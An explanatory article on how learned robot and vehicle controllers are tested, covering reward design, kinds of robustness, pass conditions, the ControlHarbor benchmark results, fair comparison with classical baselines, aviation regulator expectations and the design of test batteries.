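# How Learned Controllers Are Tested: Task Batteries and Robustness to Changed Parameters

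## Learned controllers and what it means to test one

A learned controller is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns measurements of a physical system into commands for it. Engineers train this rule instead of deriving it. Learned controllers move the joints of walking robots, steer vehicles, hold aircraft at a commanded attitude and set valves in industrial processes. Testing one means running it, and analysing it where possible, to find out whether the system does its job and whether it still does so when the load is heavier, the floor more slippery or the motor weaker than the designers assumed.

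Control engineers call the physical system, or a simulated model of it, the plant. The rule is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning that means the same as "learned controller". When connected, the plant and controller form a closed loop, in which each command moves the plant, the movement changes the next measurement, and that measurement changes the next command. A thermostat and a heated room form a closed loop. An open-loop controller sends its commands without measuring the result, so it cannot correct errors as they arise.

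*Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) explains that feedback is most useful where the model of the plant is incomplete. If a motor delivers less torque than commanded, or a gripper picks up an object of unknown mass, a feedback controller can measure the changed motion and compensate. But a late or overly strong correction pushes the plant past its target and can build up an oscillation, so a loop can be unstable even if it always corrects in the right direction.

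A rollout is one run of the closed loop, from a chosen start to the end of the task. The reward is a number, defined by the designers, that scores the plant's behaviour at each step, and the return is the sum of the rewards. The nominal plant is the plant with the parameter values that the designers assumed.

A return is only a proxy for good control, so designers have to choose the reward carefully. Fabisch, Laux and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry*, trained policies to hold a spacecraft at the right angles while it slows from 7,378 m/s to about 150 m/s. Their reward for accurate tracking is always positive, at least 0.001 per step. If it were always negative, a policy could improve its return by losing control early and ending the rollout.

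### A small example plant

Take a cart on a straight track with a target position. Let x be the cart's distance from the target in metres, positive on one side and negative on the other, and let u be the command. The plant is:

rate of change of x = k × u

With k = 1 the cart moves at exactly the commanded speed, and a weak motor lowers k. A tank obeys the same equation if x is the error in its level and u is the setting of the pump. The controller is:

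u = −K × (x as it was T seconds ago)

With K = 2 per second, a cart 1 m from the target receives a command of 2 m/s towards it. The delay T = 0.1 s combines the sensor, computer and motor delays.

On this nominal plant, a cart that starts at rest 1 m away comes within 5 cm of the target in about 1.2 seconds, without overshooting. If k is ten times larger and the controller stays the same, the cart covers 2 m in the first tenth of a second, before any new measurement takes effect. It swings 1.5 m past the target, then about 2.1 m back, and the swings keep growing. A loop's stability margin is how much change it can tolerate before its swings start to grow like this.

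The linear rule approximates a learned policy near its operating point, the state where the plant should settle (here x = 0), because a smooth policy is close to a straight line over a small enough range. The slope of that line corresponds to −K. *Extended Radial Basis Function Controller for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses this approximation in a stability argument. Its policy blends a linear controller with a nonlinear one and reduces to the linear controller at the operating point, so the blend is stable there if the linear controller is.

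The match is closer still for a network of ReLU units, which pass positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The trained pendulum controller in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is a piecewise affine function of its input, meaning that the input space is divided into regions and the controller follows an exact linear rule plus a constant in each. The stand-in fails further from the target, and the network's slope a metre away may be quite different.

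### How training produces a policy

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The network starts with arbitrary weights, the training program runs rollouts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the return. Classical design derives a control law from equations of the plant, whereas reinforcement learning treats the plant as a black box and uses only its responses, according to the review *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Training takes millions of steps, so most of it happens in a simulator, and performance often drops when the policy moves to the real machine.

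Imitation learning fits the network to recorded pairs of measurements and commands from a human operator or an existing controller, so it needs no reward. Its weakness is that the recordings cover only the situations the demonstrator encountered.

Either way, the policy fits the plant that supplied the data. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, in which the training program redraws the plant's parameters at random, usually for every rollout, without passing the values to the policy. During training, Fabisch and colleagues varied the spacecraft's mass between 1,312 and 1,968 kg (nominally 1,640 kg), along with its inertia and the speed of its flap actuators. On 100 test plants, their three purely learned policies completed the trajectory in 98 to 100% of cases, compared with 79% for the classical baseline and 93 or 94% for policies that added a learned correction to that baseline. The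 test variations overlapped those used in training, which favours the learned policies.

Domain randomisation improves the average over the sampled plants, but performance in the worst case can still be bad. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) compared domain randomisation on five simulated robots with M2TD3, which trains the policy against an adversary that chooses the parameters. Domain randomisation had the better average score on all five robots. M2TD3 had the better worst-case score on four, although results on some robots varied so much between training runs that the ranking there is uncertain.

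### Four things called robustness

Engineers worried about changed plants long before machine learning. Harold Black's negative-feedback amplifier of 1927 held the gain of long-distance telephone lines steady, and Harry Nyquist and Hendrik Bode then worked out when feedback loops become unstable. The state-space methods of the 1960s and 1970s optimised control for a given model but often tolerated errors in that model poorly. From the late 1970s, criticism of these methods led to the field of robust control. Its best-known method, H-infinity control, treats model errors as disturbances and minimises the loop's response to the worst of them.

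"Robustness" now covers at least four different properties, and the cart can show all of them if its equations gain three terms:

rate of change of x = k × (u + a) + d

u = −K × (x as it was T seconds ago + n)

Robustness to changed plant parameters concerns k and T, which may differ from their nominal values. The term d is an outside disturbance, such as a steady wind, n is a measurement error, and a is an actuator error, a difference between the command and what the motor does. A motor that is permanently 20% weaker counts as a changed parameter because the weakness is a lasting property of the plant.

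These faults can look alike from outside. The cart ends up 5 cm off target if wind pushes it at 0.1 m/s, if the motor adds 0.1 m/s to every command, or if the sensor reads 5 cm wrong. Doubling K halves the offset from the wind or the motor but doesn't change the offset from the sensor, and it makes the loop less tolerant of delay. A modest change in k causes no lasting offset, only a faster or slower approach. Calling a controller "robust" therefore tells the reader very little unless the tester names the fault.

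*Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022) found that learned policies were more sensitive to disturbances in the dynamics and observations than in the actions, and that methods designed for robustness did not consistently do much better than ordinary ones. In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of more than sixty tasks in which observations, actions and the environment can be disrupted separately. When they added random noise to the measurements or commands of a simulated running robot, performance fell quickly as the noise grew, particularly if training had not included any noise.

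Robustness also differs from adaptation. Zouitine and colleagues use the word "robustness" only for performance that holds up without further training. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (2022) similarly distinguishes robust methods, which look for a single policy that works in many altered environments, from adaptive methods, which look for one that changes quickly to fit a new environment. Adaptive control, the classical counterpart, updates the controller's parameters during operation, for instance when a robot arm lifts an unknown load.

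The distinction between robust and adaptive controllers matters in testing because an adaptive controller's result depends on what it encountered earlier, so the test has to fix that history as well as the plant. Some policies have a memory and can infer a load from the last few seconds of motion. Because their weights stay fixed, they count as robust, provided the tester clears the memory between rollouts.

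### Why a good nominal score is weak evidence

A policy's return on the nominal plant measures its performance only on that plant. Two policies can have the same return there even though one would fall over if friction decreased slightly.

In *ControlHarbor*, a benchmark of control tasks on simulated plants, Wei, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a publicly available policy for the hopper, a one-legged robot. The policy was trained with TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. On the nominal plant, it earned a return of 3532 and travelled 20.3 m. They then required it to travel only 3 m without falling on four plants with one change each: a 20% heavier torso, 30% lower friction, 20% weaker motors, or 10% stronger gravity. The policy stayed up in every run on one of these plants, stayed up in 62% of runs on another, and fell in every run on the other two.

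Controllers without neural networks can also score well on the nominal plant and fail on changed ones. Wei and colleagues also had AI coding agents write controllers as readable programs. Two of the resulting linear laws for the hopper earned nominal returns of 3450 and 3328, less than 4% apart. The higher-scoring law failed every run on all four changed plants. The other kept the robot upright and moving in 75% of runs with the heavier torso, 69% with the weaker motors and all runs with the stronger gravity, but in none with low friction. Sixteen runs per plant is a small sample, but the difference under stronger gravity, where one law failed every run and the other failed none, is unlikely to be due to chance.

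A controller's score under nominal conditions does not predict whether it will do better or worse than another controller when conditions change. The best policies that Fabisch and colleagues trained without domain randomisation beat the baseline, a PID controller, on the nominal spacecraft. A PID controller is a classical controller that responds to the present error, its accumulated past and its rate of change, and in this baseline the gains varied with the flight conditions. When the starting angles changed, the learned policies became considerably less stable than the baseline. When the flap actuators slowed to less than half their nominal speed, the baseline's performance collapsed and the purely learned policies held up better.

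Small differences in motion also matter when the system is near a limit. In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, a controller trained on a linear model of a cart and pendulum produced almost the same motion on a more faithful model of the laboratory equipment, but the cart went past its 0.2 m safety limit.

Choosing the controller with the highest return can also mean giving up robustness. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) compares four controllers for a flexible rod on a cart. A network with no guaranteed stability margin earned the highest reward. A network with a guaranteed margin earned about 2250, and a linear controller with the same guarantee earned about 1500.

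### Why nobody can read a network like a linear rule

For the cart, an engineer can skip the rollouts. Putting the controller's equation into the plant's gives:

rate of change of x = −k × K × (x as it was T seconds ago)

Three numbers determine the behaviour from every starting point. In the equation, doubling k has the same effect on the motion as doubling K, so the engineer can work out what a stronger motor would do without trying one.

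A check at the operating point doesn't establish how a network controller behaves elsewhere, because the network's slope changes from region to region and a rollout can cross many regions. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) point out in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* that the standard stability conditions for linear systems do not apply directly to network controllers. They add that deciding whether a loop with such a controller settles is in general NP-hard, even when the network has a single neuron, so no known method solves all cases in a time that stays manageable as the problem grows.

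*Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (2021) goes further, proving that stability is undecidable for a linear plant controlled by a ReLU network, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine in all cases whether the loop settles from every starting point. Both results rule out a routine calculation of the kind that works for the cart, but a proof may still be possible for a particular network and plant.

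A readable formula doesn't guarantee robustness either. An engineer could check the hopper's linear control laws line by line, but they still failed because the hopper is nonlinear and its foot repeatedly strikes the ground, which made the closed loop complex even though the controller was simple.

Most of the evidence therefore has to come from running the loop, and the order of the work matters. The tester first writes the pass conditions, so that results can't influence them, then chooses the tasks and keeps them separate from training. Next the tester measures the gain, phase and delay margins, which is quick and shows early where the loop is fragile. The tester then varies one parameter at a time to find out which ones matter, and then several together, because a policy can tolerate each change alone but fail when they are combined. All these runs involve chance, so the tester has to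 work out how many are enough. Random draws can easily miss the worst combination, so the tester also needs to search for it deliberately. Where the network and plant are small enough, a proof can cover a whole range of parameters. Finally, the tester checks the simulated results on hardware, and can judge how much a passed evaluation shows only after those trials.

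## Writing the pass conditions

A pass condition is a statement that a rollout either meets or fails, without further judgement. "The cart reaches its target quickly" is too vague, but "the cart comes within 5 cm of the target in half a second and stays there" is specific enough to check. The tester also needs to fix the starting point, the length of the rollout, the plants on which the condition has to hold and the share of rollouts that have to meet it. If the tester leaves any of these open, somebody will settle it after seeing the results, usually in the controller's favour.

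### Measures of a single rollout

Control engineers usually judge a loop by its response to a step, a sudden change in the target value. The error e is the target minus the measured output. Some measures describe the shape of the response, such as its speed and overshoot. Others add up the error or the command over the whole rollout.

An invented example shows why the return can't replace these measures. The cart has its nominal motor (k = 1) and its delay of 0.1 s, and it starts at rest 1 m from the target. The reward at each moment is −x², so the return is the negative of the squared distance added up over time. Policy A follows the linear rule with K = 4, and policy B follows it with K = 11.

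| Measure | Definition | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | minus the integral of x² | −0.089 | −0.090 |
| Rise time | time from 10% to 90% of the way to the target | 0.28 s | 0.07 s |
| Overshoot | furthest distance past the target, as a share of the step | under 0.1% | 60% |
| Settling time | time until the error stays within a fixed band, here 5% of the step | 0.37 s | 1.14 s |
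| Steady-state error | error that remains after a long time | 0 | 0 |
| Peak command | largest size of u | 4 m/s | 11 m/s |
| Control effort | integral of the size of u | 1.0 m | 3.8 m |
| Control effort rate | integral of the size of u's rate of change | 4 m/s | 41 m/s |

The returns differ by about 1%. Policy B earns more reward as it approaches the target, which it crosses after 0.09 s, but loses that advantage by overshooting by 60 cm, then by 34 cm in the other direction, and continuing in smaller swings. Because this cart moves at exactly the commanded speed, its control effort equals the distance it travels, and policy B drives 3.8 m to cover 1 m. Training on this reward would hardly favour one policy over the other, even though policy B would hit a wall half a metre behind the target.

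Policy A meets three conditions that policy B fails: it settles within 5 cm in 0.5 s, overshoots by less than 10 cm, and never commands more than 5 m/s. Each limit should come from something outside the controller, such as the length of the track or the top speed of the motor.

The definitions need as much care as the thresholds. A settling time means little without its tolerance band, which is 5% in the table but 2% in many papers. Steady-state error is a limit that no finite rollout reaches, so the tester has to measure a substitute, such as the average error over the last second. Integrated error also has several definitions. The integral of squared error (ISE) weights large errors most heavily, while the integral of time multiplied by absolute error (ITAE) gives more weight to errors that persist late in the rollout.

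Real policies show the same split between return and behaviour. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control*, Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2025) trained policies with four reinforcement learning algorithms and compared them with an LQI controller. LQI is a classical design that minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared commands, and feeds back the accumulated error to remove any lasting offset. All the learned policies were trained with the negative of that sum as their reward.

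One of the plants tested was a simulated chemical reactor whose output at first moves the wrong way after each command. Two of the learned policies, trained with the algorithms DDPG and TD-MPC2, had the same integral of squared error (ISE) on it, 1.20. The DDPG policy didn't overshoot, settled in 6.1 s, and had a control effort rate of 1.35. The TD-MPC2 policy overshot by 34.5%, settled in 8.1 s, and had a control effort rate of 3.50.

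The classical controller, LQI, also behaved differently from plant to plant. On the reactor, it had the slowest rise (3.9 s) and used the least control effort of the five, but on two masses joined by a spring, it had the fastest rise (1.4 s) and used more than twice the effort of any learned policy. A tester who had seen only the reactor results might have concluded that LQI is generally slow and uses little effort.

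Measuring the command can reveal problems that measuring the error misses. When Agyei and colleagues added measurement noise and an outside disturbance to the spring system, the policies from DDPG and TD3 tracked about equally well, with an ISE of 8.5 and 9.0. But DDPG's control effort rate was 109 and TD3's was 43. That extra activity would wear out the actuator on a machine, but a test that recorded only tracking error would have passed both policies. Agyei and colleagues therefore require results in three groups before they consider a controller usable: tracking, command quality, and robustness, which they measure with the gain and delay margins.

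### Levels, plants and a required pass rate

A walking robot has no single target value to reach, so rise time and overshoot don't describe its task. Wei and colleagues' ControlHarbor instead defines the task as an ordered set of levels. The simulated humanoid's levels are alive (stays upright), forward (travels 3 m), brisk (travels 8 m) and fast (travels 15 m). The levels for a two-link robot arm are safe, reaches, settles and tracks. Every level includes the ones below it, so a rollout that counts as brisk also counts as forward.

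Each task picks one level and asks for a controller π that satisfies up to three conditions:

Pr [ the rollout of π on plant θ with seed s meets φ ] ≥ 1 − ε, for every plant θ in Θ

J(π) ≥ ρ × J(π_RL)

C(π) = 1

In the first line, φ is the pass-or-fail test for the chosen level. The seed s fixes the starting state and all the random noise of one rollout, and Pr is the probability of a pass over seeds. Θ is a finite list containing the nominal plant and its changed versions. The tolerated failure rate ε is 0.1, so the controller has to pass in at least 90% of rollouts.

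The condition must hold for every plant separately, because a good average can hide a plant on which the controller fails. Suppose a controller passes all its rollouts on three plants and 60% of them on a fourth. Its average is 90%, but it fails the condition because 60% on any plant is too low.

The second line requires the controller to earn at least 90% of a reference policy's return. J is the expected return on the nominal plant, π_RL is the reference policy, which comes from reinforcement learning, and ρ is 0.9. For the humanoid, the reference earned 5579 and the minimum is 5020. This requirement keeps a controller from passing by moving safely but performing poorly.

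C stands for a certificate, an additional check with a yes-or-no result. The benchmark uses one for a platoon of vehicles. The grader makes the lead vehicle speed up and slow down at many frequencies, and the controller passes only if the speed variation never grows as it travels down the line. This certificate is a set of simulated measurements, so it proves nothing about the frequencies between those tested. The conditions on return and certificate apply only in tasks that declare them.

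The grader estimates each probability from rollouts on seeds that the controller's designer never sees. The locomotion tasks use 40 rollouts. If all 40 pass, the failure rate is below 7.2% with 95% confidence. At a threshold of 90%, a controller must pass at least 36 of the 40 on each plant. Wei and colleagues took the thresholds from physics or from a baseline frozen in advance, never from the results of a graded controller. Before using a task, they also checked that a known good controller passed and that a controller that does nothing failed. If their best known controller failed a task, they labelled the task open. This check takes little work to copy, and it catches conditions that no controller can meet and conditions that a robot can meet by standing still.

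### What ControlHarbor found

The benchmark has 44 tasks on 13 plants, from a pendulum to the humanoid. Wei and colleagues gave the tasks to three AI models from Anthropic working as coding agents, which could write and run programs by themselves. In each session, one agent had an hour to write one controller as a readable Python file, without neural networks or gradient-based learning. It could test its work on a few visible seeds. Of the 330 sessions, 215 produced a controller that passed.

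One task on the hopper, the humanoid and the walker (a two-legged robot that moves in a plane) required only speed and a return near the reference's. Agents passed it in one of nine sessions on the hopper and in three of nine on each of the others. Wei and colleagues then ran the passing controllers 16 times on each changed plant to see whether they stayed upright and moved forward. The table gives some of the results. SIMBICON is a hand-designed walking method that steps through a few target poses and corrects foot placement to keep its balance. Capture-point control aims each step at the spot where the robot could come to rest.

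| Controller | Return | Torso 20% heavier | Friction 30% lower | Motors 20% weaker | Gravity 10% stronger | 75 N push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, linear rule found by search | 5265 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Walker, earlier SIMBICON design | 3254 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Humanoid, SIMBICON, speed only | 6315 | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Humanoid, foot placement, speed only | 6228 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 0% |
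| Humanoid, capture point, speed only | 6125 | 100% | 88% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| Humanoid, SIMBICON, robustness required | 6027 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Humanoid, SIMBICON, robustness required | 5624 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The linear rule found by search for the walker earned a return of 5265, compared with 4701 for the reference policy trained with TD3, but it fell under all four changes. The older SIMBICON controller earned only 69% of the reference's return but stayed upright under all four. A tester who required only a minimum return would have accepted the linear rule and rejected SIMBICON.

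On the humanoid, the same method produced both fragile and robust controllers. The SIMBICON controller designed for speed alone fell under nearly every change, while the two designed under a robustness condition almost never fell and still scored above the reference's 5579. Robustness here seems to have depended on whether the specification required it. However, the robust task required only 8 m of travel and the speed task required 15 m, so some of the improvement may come from walking more slowly. Only two of nine sessions passed the robust task.

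The ordinary learned policies did no better once the plant changed. With 20% weaker motors, the walker's TD3 policy fell, and the humanoid's reference policy covered the 3 m in only 62.5% of rollouts. A policy trained only on the nominal plant is a weak comparison for a robust design, so Wei and colleagues also trained policies with domain randomisation. These policies met the basic robustness condition on the walker and the humanoid, at walking pace, but none matched the two SIMBICON controllers' combination of robustness and high return. On the hopper, the policies trained with domain randomisation passed no level, even after two million training steps.

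Pushes of 100 N reversed the order. Only a learned policy trained with random physics, pushes, noise and delay passed. It stayed up and moved forward in 95% of rollouts, compared with 67.5% for the best program from nine agent sessions. Training with pushes clearly helps in a test with pushes, but the agents also knew about the pushes and could practise against them.

No controller of either kind passed the hardest task, which combined pushes, changed physics, noise and delay. The learned policy missed by one rollout on one plant, where it passed 35 and needed 36. A result that close to the threshold is weak evidence of which side the controller belongs on, so a test report should give the pass rate on each plant along with the verdict.

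The failed sessions show that a designer's own test can be too small. In 42 of the 115 failures, the controller met the 90% requirement in the agent's last check, which meant passing all five visible seeds, but then failed on the held-out ones. Many of these agents had reasonable grounds to treat the task as finished. A single score would also have merged different kinds of failure that an engineer would respond to differently. In 57 sessions the controller passed fewer than half of the held-out rollouts, while in 20 it handled the nominal plant but failed on one changed plant. Five fell short only on return, 14 ran out of grading time and 19 were marginal.

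Levels can also help agents design controllers. Agents passed the humanoid's fast task in two of ten sessions when they started from scratch, and in seven of nine when they started from another agent's controller that had already passed the brisk level.

Most of the controllers the study graded are programs written by coding agents rather than trained networks, although an automated search resembling training set the numerical values in some of them. Each learned reference is a single checkpoint, a saved copy of the network from one training run with one seed, and a second run could have come out better or worse. The evidence that domain randomisation fails on the hopper is therefore weak. Three sessions per model and task are also too few to estimate a success rate reliably.

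In the humanoid task that combines robustness with high return, Wei and colleagues kept only the changed plants on which their nominal reference policy still passed 90% of rollouts, so the reference policy passes by construction. This guarantees that the task is possible, which is useful in a benchmark, but it would be a serious mistake in an acceptance test because it removes the conditions under which a comparable controller is known to fail.

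### Comparing with a classical controller fairly

Many pass conditions include a comparison, such as a minimum return or the phrase "at least as good as the existing controller". Such a condition means little if the baseline is weak. Almost any trained policy looks impressive next to a PID controller with carelessly chosen gains, and researchers who train policies have little incentive to spend weeks tuning those gains.

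Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) examined this problem for quadrotors, small aircraft with four rotors, in *Leveling the Playing Field*. Earlier studies had concluded that reinforcement learning tracks agile trajectories better than geometric control. A geometric controller computes the acceleration needed to reduce the position error, then turns the aircraft to the orientation that produces this acceleration. It uses explicit formulas and has only a few gains.

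Kunapuli and colleagues found three ways in which earlier comparisons had favoured the learned policy. First, the learned policy was optimised for the objective used for scoring, while the geometric controller was tuned by hand until it seemed good enough. In all four earlier head-to-head studies they list, only the learned policy was optimised for that objective. Second, some policies were trained on trajectories like those in the test, whereas engineers commonly tune a geometric controller's gains near hover, partly because a crash during tuning damages the aircraft. Third, some policies received feedforward information (the upcoming part of the trajectory), which the geometric controller lacked or used in an incomplete form.

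Their own comparison used a quadrotor with a fixed arm, and the task was to move the arm's tip along a curve. An automatic search tuned the geometric controller's eight gains on the same reward that trained the neural network. Both controllers got the same kinds of trajectory, the same range of starting states and the same information about the path ahead.

Most of the reported advantage of reinforcement learning disappeared. The learned policy recovered faster from an initial error, and the geometric controller had a smaller steady-state error. Geometric control therefore did better on slow trajectories and reinforcement learning on agile ones. Which controller is better depends on the kind of trajectory the aircraft will fly, so the tester has to decide that before naming a winner and should record the decision in the pass conditions.

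Holding a hover from the hover point is easy, but recovering to it from 2 m away takes a different skill, so Kunapuli and colleagues treat the range of starting states as part of the task. If a tester starts one controller closer to the target than another, the two controllers are performing different tasks.

Actuator limits need the same treatment. In the cart example, policy B commands 11 m/s. If the real motor can only reach 5 m/s, policy B's motion changes and policy A's doesn't, so a comparison without the limit would overstate policy B's speed. The limit has to apply to both controllers during tuning and testing. It should also cover how quickly the actuator can move. For an underwater vehicle, Agyei and colleagues limited both the rudder's angle and how quickly it could turn.

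Controllers given the same cost formula can still have different objectives. In the comparison by Agyei and colleagues, all five controllers nominally minimised the same cost, but the learned ones trained with a discount factor of 0.99 per step of 0.1 s, so an error about 7 s ahead counted half as much as an immediate one. LQI weights all errors equally, whenever they occur. On a reactor that takes 3 to 8 s to settle, this mismatch could account for a little of the difference in behaviour. LQI also had more information, because it had an exact model of each plant, while the policies had to learn by trial and error.

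Tuning effort is the hardest thing to equalise because the methods use it so differently. Wei and colleagues trained their humanoid reference for 1.8 million simulation steps, while a coding agent wrote its controller after a few hundred rollouts. Nobody can say how many engineer-hours would be equivalent. The practical answer is to tune the baseline automatically on the test's own objective and the same tasks, and to report the rollouts and hours spent on each side. If the baseline comes from a commercial drone's firmware and nobody has retuned it, the report should say so, because the comparison then measures improvement over current practice, not over what classical control can do.

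### What aviation regulators ask for

In a regulated industry, the regulator ultimately decides what counts as a pass. Aviation has gone further than most industries in specifying the evidence needed for learned components, although the European rules are still proposals.

The existing software standard, DO-178C, fits learned controllers badly because it relies on tracing each piece of code back to a written requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) points out that a trained network cannot be traced this way, because its behaviour comes from the training process and the weights, and no requirements document specifies either. ED-324, an industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, was still in development in mid-2026, with a target date of December 2026.

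On 10 November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA wrote it in response to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second notice would follow in 2026 to fit this general framework into the regulations for each area of aviation. By September 2026, EASA had not listed the second notice among its recent publications.

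The second document is a concept paper, which gives guidance and prepares later rules. EASA (2026) published its Proposed Issue 03 in June and took comments until 12 August. This version matters more for learned controllers because it adds reinforcement learning and covers "advanced automation", in which the human may be remote or absent. The previous version, from March 2024, covered only systems that assist or cooperate with people.

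EASA (2026) told a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that it expects evidence that a system performs safely and reliably throughout its declared operational domain, the set of conditions in which the applicant intends to use it. That evidence includes robustness testing, and the applicant has to link it to the aircraft's safety assessment. EASA suggests that authorities ask whether the validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how the applicant verified that the model generalises and is robust. It also expects monitoring after deployment. The amount of evidence should grow with the safety risk and with how much people rely on the system's output.

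The declared domain corresponds to Θ in ControlHarbor's formula, but it is a continuous range of conditions instead of a short list of plants, so testing four changed plants doesn't cover it. EASA's 2024 guidance suggests dividing the space of operating parameters into small boxes and checking the data and the model's stability in each. Ten parameters with five intervals each would give almost 10 million boxes. The tolerated failure rate would also have to be lower. A benchmark can let a humanoid fall in one rollout in ten, but no authority would approve a flight controller that failed that often.

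EASA sets objectives and leaves applicants to choose the tools and processes for meeting them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, therefore treats the choice of method as an open question. EASA has taken part in research to fill this gap. One project, which it managed for the European Commission, looked for acceptable ways to show that data are representative and that models generalise and are robust. In another, EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace used mathematical proof methods to check the stability and robustness of a network.

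That network estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing, and maintenance crews use its output on the ground. It doesn't control anything, so it isn't part of a closed loop. An applicant with a learned flight controller would have to show that the whole loop is robust.

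## Choosing the tasks and keeping them apart from training

A pass condition covers only the tasks and plants on which testers check it. Testers therefore run every controller on a test battery, a fixed set of tasks, plants and variations. How useful a score is depends on what the battery contains and how much of it the policy was trained on.

### Putting a battery together

When a test covers a single product, that product determines the plant, and the work it must do determines the tasks. A battery for comparing control methods needs several plants, because a method that balances a pendulum well may fail on a walking robot. In both cases, starting with an easy task and adding one difficulty at a time makes it easier to find the cause of a failure.

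The usual difficulties are instability, delay, contact, constraints and long horizons. An unstable plant, such as a pole balanced on a cart, falls over without constant correction. With delay, each correction responds to old information. Contact makes forces change abruptly when the hopper's foot lands or leaves the ground, so a small timing error can change the whole stride. Constraints, such as the ends of a track, rule out some of the quickest motions. A long horizon gives errors time to accumulate. If a kitchen robot has a 95% chance of completing each of five stages, and the stages fail independently, it finishes the whole job only 77% of the time.

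Wei and colleagues built ControlHarbor in steps of this kind. The basic humanoid task is to walk 3 m, and coding agents passed it in five of nine sessions. They passed in six of nine when the task added four changes to the robot's physics, and in three of nine when it also added noise and delay. Nine sessions are too few to conclude much from the drop from six to three. The effect of noise and delay is clearer in the learned reference policy, which passed the basic task but covered the 3 m in only 5% of rollouts when they were added.

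Tasks can also be too easy or too hard to rank controllers. Every agent session passed both the standard landing task and its robust version on ControlHarbor's simulated lunar lander. Such a task does not help compare controllers, but an acceptance test might still include it because a failure would be alarming.

A changed task also has to remain possible. For *LIBERO-RIG*, a benchmark for robot arms, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirmed that at least one controller could solve the task under each changed condition, either one of the tested policies or a controller that knew the exact fault. Without such a check, a low score may only mean that the camera could no longer see the target.

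### What existing batteries vary

*safe-control-gym* (2021) is a small battery meant to bring control engineers and reinforcement learning researchers together. It gives the controller access to the plant's equations, so classical designs that need a model can be tested on the same tasks as learned controllers. The table compares it with three batteries from earlier sections.

| Battery | Plants and tasks | What it varies | Main gaps |
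|---|---|---|---|
| safe-control-gym | cart with pole, quadrotor moving in one or two dimensions; hold a position or track a path | commands, measurements, inertia; also sets constraints | contact, walking, flight in three dimensions |
| RRLS | six simulated robots, from a cart with a pole to a humanoid that stands up | one to three masses or friction values, or outside forces | delay, sensor noise, motor strength |
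| Robust-Gymnasium | over sixty tasks with legged robots, arms, hands and mazes | observations, rewards, commands, body shape, gravity, wind | a single fixed list of conditions |
| ControlHarbor | 13 plants, including vehicle platoons, arms and legged robots | physics, noise, delay, pushes | hardware |

In RRLS, Zouitine and colleagues divide each parameter's range into a regular grid and run the policy several times at every grid point. For the hopper, the torso mass ranges from 0.1 to 3.0, but its nominal value is 3.53, so every torso on the grid is lighter than nominal. A policy could do well on this grid and still fall with the 20% heavier torso that ControlHarbor uses.

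In Robust-Gymnasium, Gu and colleagues let users build their own tests by choosing a task, the part of the loop to disturb, the kind of disturbance and how often it occurs, though not every task supports every disturbance. This flexibility helps users find weaknesses, but two laboratories that report results on Robust-Gymnasium may have run quite different tests, so a report has to list the chosen conditions.

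All these plants come from robotics and vehicles. BOPTEST provides detailed building simulations for testing heating and ventilation controllers, and scores them on discomfort, energy use and cost. PC-Gym provides simulated chemical plants, with constraints and disturbances, for testing process controllers. Buildings and chemical plants often respond over minutes or hours, so a controller's results on fast-moving robots are a poor guide to its performance there.

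### Testing an algorithm and testing a policy

Researchers mostly use task batteries to test algorithms. They train a new policy on each task, usually with several training seeds, and average the results. The average indicates how well the algorithm will work for others who train with it. An engineer about to install a controller needs instead to test that particular network with its weights frozen.

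Testing an algorithm and testing a single controller it trained can give very different impressions. In *Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning for Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) ran the algorithm DQN 250 times on the task of balancing a pole on a cart, with the same default settings each time. The return, averaged over training, was near 20 in about 70% of the runs and near 250 in the rest. The overall mean is about 90, but hardly any of the runs had a return close to that. An engineer who trains once gets a good run or a bad one, and can't predict which from the algorithm's average.

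The opposite inference, from one excellent policy to the algorithm that trained it, is just as weak, because that policy may be the luckiest of twenty training runs. Zouitine and colleagues trained each algorithm with ten seeds, so their results are better suited to comparing algorithms than ControlHarbor's single checkpoints are.

### Tuning separately for each task

Hyperparameters are settings that the designer chooses before training, such as the size of each learning step. Many studies tune them separately for every task and report the best result on each, which makes the algorithm look better than it is.

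Suppose an algorithm has two possible settings and is scored from 0 to 1 on each task. Setting A scores 0.9 on balancing and 0.3 on walking, while setting B scores 0.4 and 0.9. A study that tunes the setting separately for each task would report 0.9 on both. Anyone who has to use one setting for both tasks would average 0.65 at best, but readers can't tell this from the published scores.

Patterson and colleagues propose choosing one setting for all tasks. The tester runs every setting a few times on every task, converts the scores to a common scale, and picks the setting with the best average. The tester then reruns that setting many times with new training seeds, so that a lucky first run can't inflate the final score.

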